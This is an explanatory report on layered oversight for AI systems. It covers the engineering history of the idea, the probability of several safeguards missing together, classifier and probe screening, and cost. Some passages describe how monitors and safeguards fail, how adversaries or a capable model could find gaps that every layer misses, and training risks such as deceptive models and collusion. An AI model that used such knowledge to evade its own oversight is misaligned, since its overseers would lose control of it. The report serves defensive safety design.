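# Layered oversight and defence-in-depth for AI systems: design and cost

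## What layered oversight is and where the idea comes from

Layered oversight means guarding an AI system with several safeguards, or layers, that each prevent, detect or limit the same harm, so that the harm gets through only if all of them fail. Older industries call this defence in depth, and AI developers use that name too.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to make a dangerous virus spread more easily. The first obstacle is the account, since the developer may have required proof of identity to open it or may have closed it over earlier misuse. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science guided by more than 100 experts, lists both among the measures AI companies use. If the account is in good standing, the request reaches the model, which the developer has trained to refuse such requests. Training sometimes fails, and the model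 may start to answer. A classifier, a model that scores text or behaviour as harmful or harmless, reads the request and the answer and can cut the answer off. If the classifier misses the harm, the answer goes through, but a copy of the conversation stays in the developer's logs. An automated review of those logs may later connect the conversation with other odd requests from the same account and pass the case to a human investigator, who reads the history and can shut the account down.

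Nobody expects any of these five layers to be perfect. A layer's miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through. If 1,000 people send a request like this one and 50 get past the classifier, its miss rate is 5%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags or blocks. A developer can usually lower one rate only by raising the other. If the classifier is set to block at a lower score, it will stop more would-be poisoners but also turn away more biology students. Turning those students away is part of the safety tax, which is the money, performance, time or use that a developer loses by adding a safeguard.

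### Reactors, chemical plants and computer networks

The nuclear industry gave the idea its best-known form. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, starts from the US nuclear regulator's definition, under which "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon". An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency divides a reactor's defences into five levels, from preventing departures from normal operation, through preventing damage to the core, to limiting the consequences of a release. (Other agencies count as few as two levels.) American fire rules for reactors follow the same pattern on a smaller scale. They require the operator to prevent fires, detect and put out those that start, and ensure that the plant can still shut down safely if a fire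 keeps burning. Emergency response is therefore part of the design from the beginning, alongside the barriers.

Nuclear engineers also worked out how to make several barriers protect better than the best single one. Ee and colleagues give three principles: independence, so that one cause does not defeat several layers; diversity of design, in case one type of equipment has an undiscovered fault; and redundancy, which means having backups. When layers are not independent, one condition can make several fail together, which is called a common-cause failure. Fukushima Daiichi had plenty of backup power in 2011, but the tsunami disabled emergency generators and several backup batteries at once because the same water could reach them.

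In an older example, from January 1961, an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation sequence. That bomb had four safety mechanisms. According to Ee and colleagues, the fall disengaged one and the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more, leaving only a low-voltage switch. Counting the mechanisms beforehand would therefore have overstated the bomb's protection against this accident.

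The chemical industry contributed a method for counting safeguards, called layer of protection analysis. Engineers take one specific accident, such as an overfilled tank, and list the safeguards that could keep it from causing a release. They credit a safeguard with reducing the risk only if it works independently of the original fault and of the other safeguards on the list. A second alarm on the same faulty sensor would not count, for example, though a relief valve may. The engineers then estimate each qualifying safeguard's probability of failure and use these estimates to calculate the remaining risk.

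The US National Security Agency promoted defence in depth for information systems, and the Department of Defense wrote it into a directive in 2002. Unlike a natural hazard such as a tsunami, an intruder looks for the weakest defence and can try again with a different method. Defences can also become less secure as new flaws are found. Ee and colleagues put the number of newly disclosed vulnerabilities in common software at about 20,000 a year when they wrote, so a layer that was sound may have a known flaw a few months later. Security practitioners never agreed on one scheme for arranging their layers. Some sort them into physical, technical and administrative controls, while others follow the path an intruder would take from the edge of the network to the data. Ee and colleagues regard this variety as a reasonable response to a threat that keeps changing.

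They also think, with good reason, that AI developers should borrow more from computer security than from nuclear power. Reactors come in few designs and fail in few ways, and operators can usually bring them to a safe state by shutting them down. A developer can switch off a chatbot too, but that cannot take back an answer that someone has already read. Engineers can also estimate how often a pump will break, whereas software faults are systematic, meaning that they come from the way the whole system works and do not occur at a steady rate.

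Most people now associate layered defence with the Swiss cheese model of James Reason, a psychologist who studied human error. Each defence is a slice of cheese with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up and a hazard passes through every slice. Reason distinguished the immediate mistake, which he called the active failure, from the underlying latent failures that may have been there for years, such as a poor design or an alarm that somebody switched off. The model shifted attention from the last person to make a mistake to the condition of all the defences. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) drew AI safeguards this way in *Second Key Update*, an interim supplement to the international report, whose 2026 edition has a similar diagram.

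The Swiss cheese model makes AI safeguards look a little more reliable than they are. Its slices look separate and their holes look random, so a gap through every slice seems like bad luck. But an attacker who can try repeatedly is searching for such a gap, and two safeguards that learned from the same data may have holes in the same place.

### Three meanings of "layer"

People use "layered" for arrangements that protect in quite different ways, so the number of layers means little without knowing which kind they are.

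Some layers are duplicates. A plant keeps a spare pump because pumps wear out, and two are unlikely to wear out on the same day. Duplication works much less well for software. Two copies of one classifier give the same text the same score, so a dangerous request that gets past the first also gets past the second. A spare copy does help if the server running the first one crashes.

Other layers are different safeguards that cover different gaps. Bengio and colleagues give an example from public health, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing each stop only some infections but together stop many more. Account checks, refusals and classifiers can complement each other in the same way, provided they really are different. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safeguards for AI systems that plan with an internal model of their surroundings, warns that defence in depth is "not simple duplication".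 It recommends that safeguards rely on partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted component does not defeat them all. Independent authority matters because two review teams with different tools still share a weakness if both report to the same manager, who has a launch date to meet.

A third kind of layer acts only after something has gone wrong, to limit the damage. In the chatbot example, these layers are the log review and the investigator, which cannot take back the answer but can prevent another like it. Some layers of this kind are outside the developer's control. Bengio and colleagues count controls on the materials for a biological attack, such as reagents, as part of defence in depth for AI, because a person with instructions still needs the materials to carry them out.

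A cascade is a common design that looks like a stack of layers but behaves differently. A cheap check examines every case, and a more expensive check examines only the cases the first one flags. The cheap check may be a probe, a very small classifier that reads the internal activity of the model it monitors. The escalation rate, the share of cases that one check passes to the next, largely determines the cost. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) numbers the parts of the company's internal monitoring from Layer 0, which consists of probes, to Layer 3, followed by human response. A pure cascade saves money and lets later checks clear up the first check's false alarms, but they cannot catch what it missed because they never receive the cases it let pass.

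### Why AI developers adopted it

Developers combine several safeguards because no single method has proved reliable enough. Bengio and colleagues give this reason in the November 2025 update, adding that when one layer fails, another may still stop a harmful event. They also report on attacks that use inputs crafted to get around a model's safeguards. The success rate of these attacks had been falling for major models released up to the summer of 2025, but attackers with ten attempts still succeeded about half the time.

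The other methods also have weaknesses. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues rate content filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but add that the filters need extra computing power and that some attacks defeat them. Closed environments limit both the harm and the work an AI agent can do. Human overseers are slow and tend to trust the machine more than they should.

In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with additional safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. When a developer cannot show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the argument for releasing it depends on the safeguards.

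The wording of the international reports followed this change in practice. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 says that several independent and overlapping layers "may be advisable". The November update described developers as already adopting the strategy. The February 2026 edition defines it as layers of independent safeguards, arranged so that if one fails, others can still prevent harm, and includes technical, organisational and societal measures. How much protection the layers give together depends on their independence, which the definition states as an aim and a developer may not have achieved. Bengio and colleagues add that the approach addresses accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, but may do less about systemic risks such as effects on employment.

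OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* states the principle: "We stack interventions to create safety through redundancy." In nuclear engineering, redundancy means having backups, but most of OpenAI's safeguards differ in kind from one another. In a post of August 2026, the company grouped them under three headings. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, monitoring detects worrying behaviour so that people can respond, alignment makes harmful or unauthorised actions less likely, and security measures limit what a system can reach. An incident in July involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had pushed the company in this direction. It showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security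 incident*. OpenAI also acknowledged that meeting higher security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

### The families of layers and the stages of a model's life

Most safeguards around an AI system fall into five families: monitoring, testing, access limits, human review and outside supervision. The model's own training is also a layer, though not strictly oversight. GovAI's August 2026 survey, *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, divides the field slightly differently, placing data filtering and later training at the model level, monitoring and access control at the deployment level, and pre-release evaluations at the governance level.

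Layers can act at three stages, and the stage matters as much as what the layer does. During training, the developer is still changing the model and running it on research computers. The company's staff then use it internally, often as an agent that writes and runs code. Public release opens it to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* follows the same three stages. The table gives typical examples, and few companies will have all of them. In the table, a sandbox is a closed computing environment that restricts what a model can access, and red-teaming means paid or official attempts to defeat a safeguard to measure how well it works.

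| Family | Training | Internal use | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Automated checks on the model's actions during training runs | Checks on the actions of agents working for staff | Classifiers on requests and answers; review of logs |
| Testing | Capability tests on unfinished versions | Tests of behaviour before staff get access | Final evaluations; red-teaming of the safeguards |
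| Access limits | Sandboxes; restricted internet access | Permissions for staff and agents | Account checks; staged release |
| Human review | Engineers who can halt a run | Investigators who follow up alarms | Investigators who can close accounts |
| Outside supervision | Scrutiny of the developer's safety argument | Assessors inside the company | Government testing; duties to report incidents |

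A developer can set a gate between the stages, which a model may pass only if specified test results or safeguards are in place. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold for dangerous capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, the company requires safeguards during development as well, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

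Everyone in that chain belongs to the company whose product is awaiting approval, which is the main argument for outside supervision. One form of it is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with nearly the same access as a company's own staff. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organisations in a pilot of this kind: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

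Oversight layers have also been moving to earlier stages. A classifier on a public chatbot can't address problems a model causes while still in training, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development, faster than several of the practices for managing them have adapted. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes a check much earlier than the one at release. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power already use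 safety cases. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" for AI and acknowledges that matching the rigour of those fields will be hard, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody has studied before.

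## How much protection several layers give together

The quickest way to estimate what several layers achieve together is to multiply their miss rates. If a classifier lets through 10% of harmful requests and a second layer lets through 10% of those, 1% get past both. A third layer of the same quality would cut that to 0.1%. In general, the joint miss rate of n layers is

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the miss rate of one layer.

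Under this product rule, several weak layers can protect better than one strong layer, provided they fail independently, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance that the next will miss. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares one safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, all of them fail together only once in ten billion cases. But if they all fail in exactly the same cases, the joint failure rate is still 10%, and nine of them add no protection.

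Each layer must also be able to detect the harm it is meant to stop. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give an invented example of an insurance company's assistant. For one kind of malicious request, the model refuses 60%, a classifier on the input catches 70% and a filter on the output catches 50%, so 6% get through all three. The same three layers catch none of the attempts to retrieve records that the user has no right to see. Only a permission check on the documents stops those attempts, so the assistant has a single layer against that harm.

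### Layer of protection analysis

Chemical engineers use the product rule to decide whether a plant needs more safety equipment, and they have strict rules about which safeguards they may count in it. Dow and other companies developed layer of protection analysis in the 1990s with the Center for Chemical Process Safety, according to *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* by Chambers (2020) of Britain's Health and Safety Executive. To count as a layer, a safeguard must be independent, prevent the accident when it works as designed, and be auditable, meaning that someone can check it still works, according to *LOPA*, an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. Engineers usually settle independence and effectiveness during the analysis, but *Auditing IPLs Using Safety Critical Functions Manuals* notes that they often leave auditability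 until somebody has to do the audit.

Chambers works through the example of a petrol tank that a ship fills about 50 times a year. The feared accident is the one that happened at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005, when a tank overflowed and the vapour exploded. The analysis starts with an error that could set it off. Staff connect the wrong tank about once in 200 fills, or 0.25 times a year. The overflow causes an explosion of this kind only if the weather is calm (a 3% chance) and the vapour ignites (80%). Three layers could stop it: a high-level alarm with an operator to respond, a second operator who checks the level separately, and an automatic cut-off. Each has a 10% chance of failing. The expected frequency is therefore

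0.25 × 0.03 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000006

or six explosions in a million years. The target in the example is one in ten million years, so three layers are not enough. After adding four other ways in which the accident could start, Chambers finds that the site needs a further safeguard that fails no more than about once in 220 times.

An accident can also start with a gauge that sticks or reads low. The high-level alarm relies on the same gauge, so the analysis gives it no credit in this case and sets its probability of failure to 1 instead of 0.1, which makes the estimated accident frequency ten times higher. A similar rule would suit AI systems. If a model produces a harmful answer because it misunderstood the request, a checker built on the same model should get little credit for catching it.

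The 10% figures also partly reflect a rule. Neither the alarm nor the cut-off meets the industry's standard for safety equipment, so the engineers may not claim a failure rate below 10% for either, even if a detailed calculation gives a lower one.

Companies do not always follow these rules. After Buncefield, *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 analyses that fuel depot operators had submitted to the regulator. Many failed to show that their layers were independent, and the same level sensor or controller often seemed to serve more than one layer. One company listed the failure of its gauge as a cause of the accident but still counted alarms as protection, even though they would fail with the gauge. Most analyses took 10% failure rates from a published standard without evidence that these rates fitted the site.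 Only one included a test of how much its result depended on its assumptions.

These analysts were dealing with tanks, valves and float switches, which are much better understood than language models. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) draw on long experience with critical systems such as aircraft controls. They have little doubt that adding a different kind of component makes a system more reliable, but they find it very difficult to quantify the improvement. A developer can therefore have good reason to add a layer and still be unable to defend, in a safety case, a figure for how much protection it adds.

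### When layers miss the same cases

Most pairs of layers fall somewhere between complete independence and complete overlap. Their correlation, r, measures where. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both layers miss exactly the same cases. For two layers that examine the same input,

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

The joint miss rate of two layers is the product of their individual miss rates plus a term for the overlap between their misses. If each layer misses 10% and the correlation between their misses is 0.3, the overlap adds 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 2.7 percentage points, so the joint miss rate is 3.7% instead of 1%.

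*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula for pairs of AI models that check the same claims, and also gives its limits. Two layers together cannot miss more than the better one misses alone. If one misses 10% and the other 5%, together they miss 0.5% when their misses are independent and 5% in the worst case, so knowing each layer's miss rate leaves a tenfold uncertainty about the pair's joint rate.

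The same correlation does far more damage to good layers than to poor ones:

| Miss rate of each layer | Joint rate if independent | Joint rate if r = 0.3 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 32.5% | 1.3 times |
| 10% | 1% | 3.7% | 3.7 times |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.31% | 31 times |

The failures of different layers can be correlated even if separate teams built them with no contact, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose two layers each miss 5% of easy harmful requests and 55% of hard ones, and 90% of harmful requests are easy. Each layer then misses 10% overall. If their misses are independent within each group, both layers miss 0.25% of the easy requests and about 30% of the hard ones, or 3.25% overall, compared with 1% if their misses were independent across all requests. Strigini's *Achieving effective diversity between redundant software-based components* reports that all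 the empirical evidence shows some benefit from diverse software, but finds the usual advice, to develop the components separately and make them as different as possible, insufficient for most practical decisions.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often layers miss the same harmful actions. The test used 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database, of which 560 were harmful enough to block. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that looked for patterns in the action's text. The others were AI judges, language models that read the action and return a verdict. The rules missed 13.4% of the harmful actions and one judge missed 10.5%, so if their misses were independent, both would miss about 1.4%. The measured figure was 1.3%, or 7 actions. Yang also paired that judge with another that missed 10.5%. Independent misses would overlap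 on 1.1% of the harmful actions, but the two judges both missed 5.2%, or 29 actions.

Yang also expresses the results as an equivalent number of independent layers. On a strict count, which does not treat referring an action to a human as stopping it, any two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules plus one judge to 1.9 to 2.1. Even four judges were equivalent to fewer than two.

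On a separate set of cases, mostly about cloud services and other areas the fixed rules did not cover, the rules missed 53%. A layer that misses about half of what reaches it adds little protection, even if it is independent of the other layers. Yang cautions that the tests found no correlation between the rules and the judges but did not establish that they were independent. Yang also could not determine why the judges overlapped. Estimates of how much of the overlap was due to hard cases ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on how Yang measured difficulty.

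Taking the second checker from another developer may help less than expected. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models from five families judge the same claims, and used probes to read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly. Individual models were wrong fairly often, so much of the joint error came from the first term of the formula, which a lower correlation does not affect.

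Better accuracy matters at least as much as diversity for weak checkers, but diversity becomes relatively more important as checkers get stronger. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlapped more when the models were individually accurate or came from the same developer. AI checkers may therefore become more correlated as they improve, just as correlation starts to matter most. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes independence as "the resource that defence in depth spends" in its discussion of software that AI models write, defend and test.

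### Why extra layers stop helping

The correlation formula covers two layers. For a longer stack, reliability engineers often use a simple common-cause model, which divides each layer's failures into two parts. A share b comes from a cause that defeats every layer at once, and the rest are independent. For n layers with the same miss rate p,

joint miss rate ≈ bp + ((1−b)p)ⁿ

Yang calls the shared portion by its usual engineering name, the beta factor. With p at 10% and b at 10%, the results are:

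| Number of layers | Product rule | Common-cause model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

Adding layers shrinks only the second term, and the first, bp, stays at 1%. In this example, a fourth layer would lower the joint miss rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, whereas halving the shared portion of a three-layer stack would lower it to about 0.6%.

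Yang's results are close to what this model predicts. For the two judges that each missed 10.5% and jointly missed 5.2%, the formula gives a b of about 46%. At that value, adding more judges of the same kind could not get the joint miss rate much below 5%. When Yang added a third judge from the same company, the joint rate fell only to 4.6%.

The model is crude because a real shared cause may defeat three of five layers, and b is unknown until someone measures it. It is still useful for asking what the layers have in common. Darapaneni and colleagues give two common causes for AI systems: layers built on the same family of models, and layers that handle the same language badly. A company that serves users in Telugu cannot rely on miss rates measured in English, since its input and output classifiers may both perform worse in Telugu. A better classifier of the same kind would not solve this,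 but one trained on Telugu might.

### Blocking on one flag or on two

Two checks can be combined in two basic ways. If either can block a request, as assumed so far, a harmful request must get past both, so the miss rates multiply. A harmless request must also pass both, so the false alarm rates roughly add up. If both must agree before a request is blocked, as in a cascade, the false alarm rates multiply and the miss rates roughly add up.

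Suppose that the first check misses 5% of harmful requests and flags 10% of harmless ones, while the second misses 10% and flags 1%. If the checks are independent, the two arrangements give:

| Arrangement | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Either may block | 5% × 10% = 0.5% | 1 − (90% × 99%) = 10.9% |
| Both must agree (cascade) | 1 − (95% × 90%) = 14.5% | 10% × 1% = 0.1% |

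For a service that receives 100,000 harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones, the first arrangement stops 995 of the harmful requests and turns away 10,900 harmless ones. The cascade stops 855 and turns away 100, and it runs the second check on only about 11% of the traffic. The better choice depends on the harm being filtered. A developer worried about mass-casualty weapons might accept turning away many more harmless requests to stop another 140 harmful ones, while one filtering rude language probably would not.

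Correlation affects the two arrangements in opposite ways. When either check may block, overlapping misses are bad because the second check doesn't catch what the first missed. Overlapping misses do less harm in a cascade, since a request that both checks miss counts only once towards the total. With complete overlap, the cascade in this example would miss 10% instead of 14.5%. But overlapping false alarms hurt a cascade. If the second check flags the same innocent chemistry questions as the first, it cannot clear them, and the false alarm rate could rise from 0.1% to 1%.

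For real systems, it is safer to measure the assembled stack than to calculate its performance from the parts. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) did both for a stack of seven safeguards around a language model. The calculated refusal rate for harmless test prompts was 60%, but the measured rate was 83%. The calculation also understated how many attacks got through. One reason for such gaps is that layers usually run in sequence, and an early layer may change the text that a later one receives.

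### Do training techniques share their weaknesses?

In a theoretical study, Dung and Mai ask the same question about techniques for training a model to behave safely. They take seven techniques and seven conditions that could make a technique fail, and judge from published research whether each condition would threaten each technique.

The most familiar technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind of answer they prefer. A variant replaces the human raters with an AI. Weak-to-strong training uses a less capable supervisor to train a more capable model. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds the internal activity linked to a concept such as honesty and modifies it. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI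 systems, which are then trained on the combined results. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.

Developers may not use a safety technique if its safety tax, the added expense or lost performance, is too high. A sudden jump in ability could also make a technique ineffective. A model might learn early in training to fake good behaviour, or several AI systems might collude. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas. Some techniques also fail if judging an answer is no easier than producing one. A model may also behave well in training but generalise dangerously to new situations.

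In the table, "yes" means that Dung and Mai think the condition threatens the technique.

| Technique | High safety tax | Sudden jump | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to judge | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
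| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are cheap and fit easily into how companies already train models, but they share nearly all their failure modes, largely because they depend on the same training process. Using all three would therefore give much less protection than three independent techniques would. The techniques with the fewest shared weaknesses, Scientist AI and iterated amplification, cost the most. Debate and representation engineering look like a promising pair because bad generalisation is the only failure mode they share, although Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable general model trained with debate.

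These results are best treated as hypotheses to test. A "yes" means only that the chance of failure is not negligible, so the table cannot give a value for r or b. Two techniques with the same failure mode might also fail on different occasions. Some entries are debatable. The paper's summary table lists iterated amplification as not prone to early deception or collusion, but its discussion says the technique may be prone to both. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory. They left out monitoring, evaluations and governance controls, which they consider promising additions to defence in depth because these work so differently from training.

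### An adversary who looks for the gap

The calculations so far assume that harmful cases do not change in response to the layers. An intelligent adversary can search for a request that several unrelated safeguards all miss, and then reuse it. On this objection, the correlation between failures in ordinary tests hardly matters, because the adversary can make the layers fail together. A capable model trying to evade its own safeguards would raise the same problem.

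The objection is right about what the measurements can show. Nobody in Yang's study adapted their actions to get past the checks, and Yang warns developers not to treat a score near two layers as protection against someone who targets the cases that both miss. Alotaibi and Ahmed used attacks that adapted to each safeguard. Only one of their seven safeguards stopped most attacks of the first kind, cutting their success rate from 74% to 3%. The same safeguard let through 19% of attacks of a second kind, which had a thirtieth of the computing budget. A layer's miss rate under attack therefore also depends on the attacker and the model.

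Still, each layer adds work even for an adversary who can defeat them all. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a second layer helps whenever it blocks anything that the first lets through, and that correlation reduces this gain without removing it. In the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.3, the second layer still cuts the miss rate from 10% to 3.7%. The attacker also needs one request that works against both layers, and progress against one may be useless against the other, as when wording that fools a classifier has no effect on an identity check. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and diversity in security*, argue that some basic lessons from probability models of reliability also apply to security, where many people already considered duplication without diversity useless against systematic attack.

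The lower a system's miss rate, the more attempts an attacker will usually need. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker with ten tries would get through at least once 65% of the time if the system missed 10% of attacks, 31% of the time if it missed 3.7%, and 10% of the time if it missed 1%. Even with a 1% miss rate, an attacker with a hundred tries would get through 63% of the time. Real attackers learn from their failures, so these figures probably overstate the protection. The delay is most valuable when another layer detects the failed attempts and closes the account before the attacker can make many more.

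## Screening what users ask and what models answer

A classifier is usually the only layer that can stop a harmful answer while the model is still writing it. It has little time, because chatbots write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and most services show each token to the user almost as soon as the model produces it.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) described Anthropic's first system for this, which used two language models retrained as classifiers. The input classifier scores the whole request, and the system refuses it if the score is above a threshold. Otherwise the model starts to answer, and after every token the output classifier estimates from the text so far how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If that estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops the answer. Text already on the screen stays there, so a classifier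 that detects harm only at the end of an answer is too late. The output classifier stores its earlier calculations and processes only the new token each time, which limits the compute needed to check every token.

The name "constitutional" comes from the written list of rules used to generate the training data. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes examples of allowed and forbidden requests and answers, and the developers add translations, paraphrases and ordinary harmless conversations. To cover a new danger, they change the rules and generate new examples.

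Screening can fail even with a good classifier if the surrounding software has bugs. During Anthropic's tests, a bug let some answers continue briefly after the output classifier had flagged them.

### Where to set the threshold

Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false alarms, then tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most test attacks within those limits. The classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points of refusals on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use, and at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

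These limits have to be strict because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 of every million requests are harmful. A classifier with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would block about 1,000 harmless requests per million. Even if it also caught all 100 harmful ones, about ten of every eleven blocked requests would be harmless.

Google DeepMind put a price on each kind of error instead. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on several sets of test prompts:

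weighted error = (w₁ × error₁ + w₂ × error₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

False alarms on ordinary requests have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions 2. One more percentage point of false alarms on ordinary requests therefore counts as much as ten more points of missed attacks. The weights also affect which users are wrongly flagged. With a threshold chosen this way, the team's preferred probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests but 6.7% of harmless security questions, so people who work in security would be wrongly flagged about ten times as often as everyone else.

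### Anthropic's first system and its successor

Anthropic's prototype was far too strict for a product, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chatbot service. For the improved version, Sharma and colleagues used smaller classifiers, wrote many more rules about what is harmless and reset the thresholds. This version added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations. In automated tests on chemical weapons, the protected model refused more than 95% of attack attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers.

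The same study used the stricter prototype and a sample of prompts from the company's red-teaming programme to measure what each successive layer contributed. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts. Safety training reduced this to 14%, adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The output classifier stopped three-quarters of the attacks that had got past the other two layers, even though both classifiers had learned from the same rules.

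Further red-teaming found weaknesses in the pair of classifiers. An answer may look harmless without the question, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two classifiers with one that checks the answer together with the request. High-risk discoveries per attempt fell by about half. A discovery counted as high-risk if it drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. But the new classifier ran a larger model on every answer, so the safeguard needed 50% more compute. Most of the team's later work aimed to reduce this.

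### Why a probe costs almost nothing

To choose each new token, a language model passes the text through dozens of processing stages, and each stage produces a long list of numbers. These numbers are the model's internal activity. A separate classifier has to process the whole text again to produce numbers of its own. A probe uses the ones that the model has already calculated. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

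score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The h's are the model's numbers, and the w's and b are values the probe learned in training. A standard function then turns the score into a probability.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every processing stage of the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. They estimate that running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier takes about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. Anthropic had already found in 2025 that filtering Claude 3.5 Sonnet's conversations with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku raised running costs by about 25%. Its best method of reusing Sonnet's own calculations added only as much work as one extra processing stage.

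Training a probe to judge unfinished answers takes care because a harmless answer and a dangerous one may share the same harmless opening. Each conversation has a single label in the training data, so ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues changed the training so that errors count most at the tokens with the highest scores. The probe then receives almost no penalty for giving the opening a low score, but a large penalty for confidently flagging a harmless conversation. They also average the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word does not stop an answer. Both changes reduced the share of attacks that got through.

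A probe needs little arithmetic, but it can still slow the model it monitors. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a probe on a large Reflection AI model running on four graphics processors with 64 simultaneous users. When the probe shared one of those processors, output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. When the probe ran on a fifth processor of its own, output fell by only 0.6%, but output per processor was about a fifth lower because the setup now used five processors instead of four. Sharing is therefore much cheaper for a service of that size.

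Some of the delay comes from holding back each token until its score arrives. *Undercurrent* (2026), which presents an open-source tool for running probes on live models, distinguishes probes that can stop an answer before the next token from those that run alongside the model and add no delay. A probe that runs alongside may flag text only after the user has read it.

Probes also need upkeep because each one depends on the internal numbers of one particular model version, whereas a text classifier can guard a new model without changes. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that earlier research had not systematically tested whether probes remain reliable after routine updates. A developer that frequently updates its models has to keep retesting its probes, and the arithmetic above does not include that work.

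### What a cascade costs

In a cascade, the average cost of checking one conversation is

C = c₁ + e × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the first check, c₂ is the cost of the second, and e is the escalation rate.

Anthropic's first cascade put a classifier about a third of the size and price in front of the main one, and it passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second check costs 1, then

C = 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

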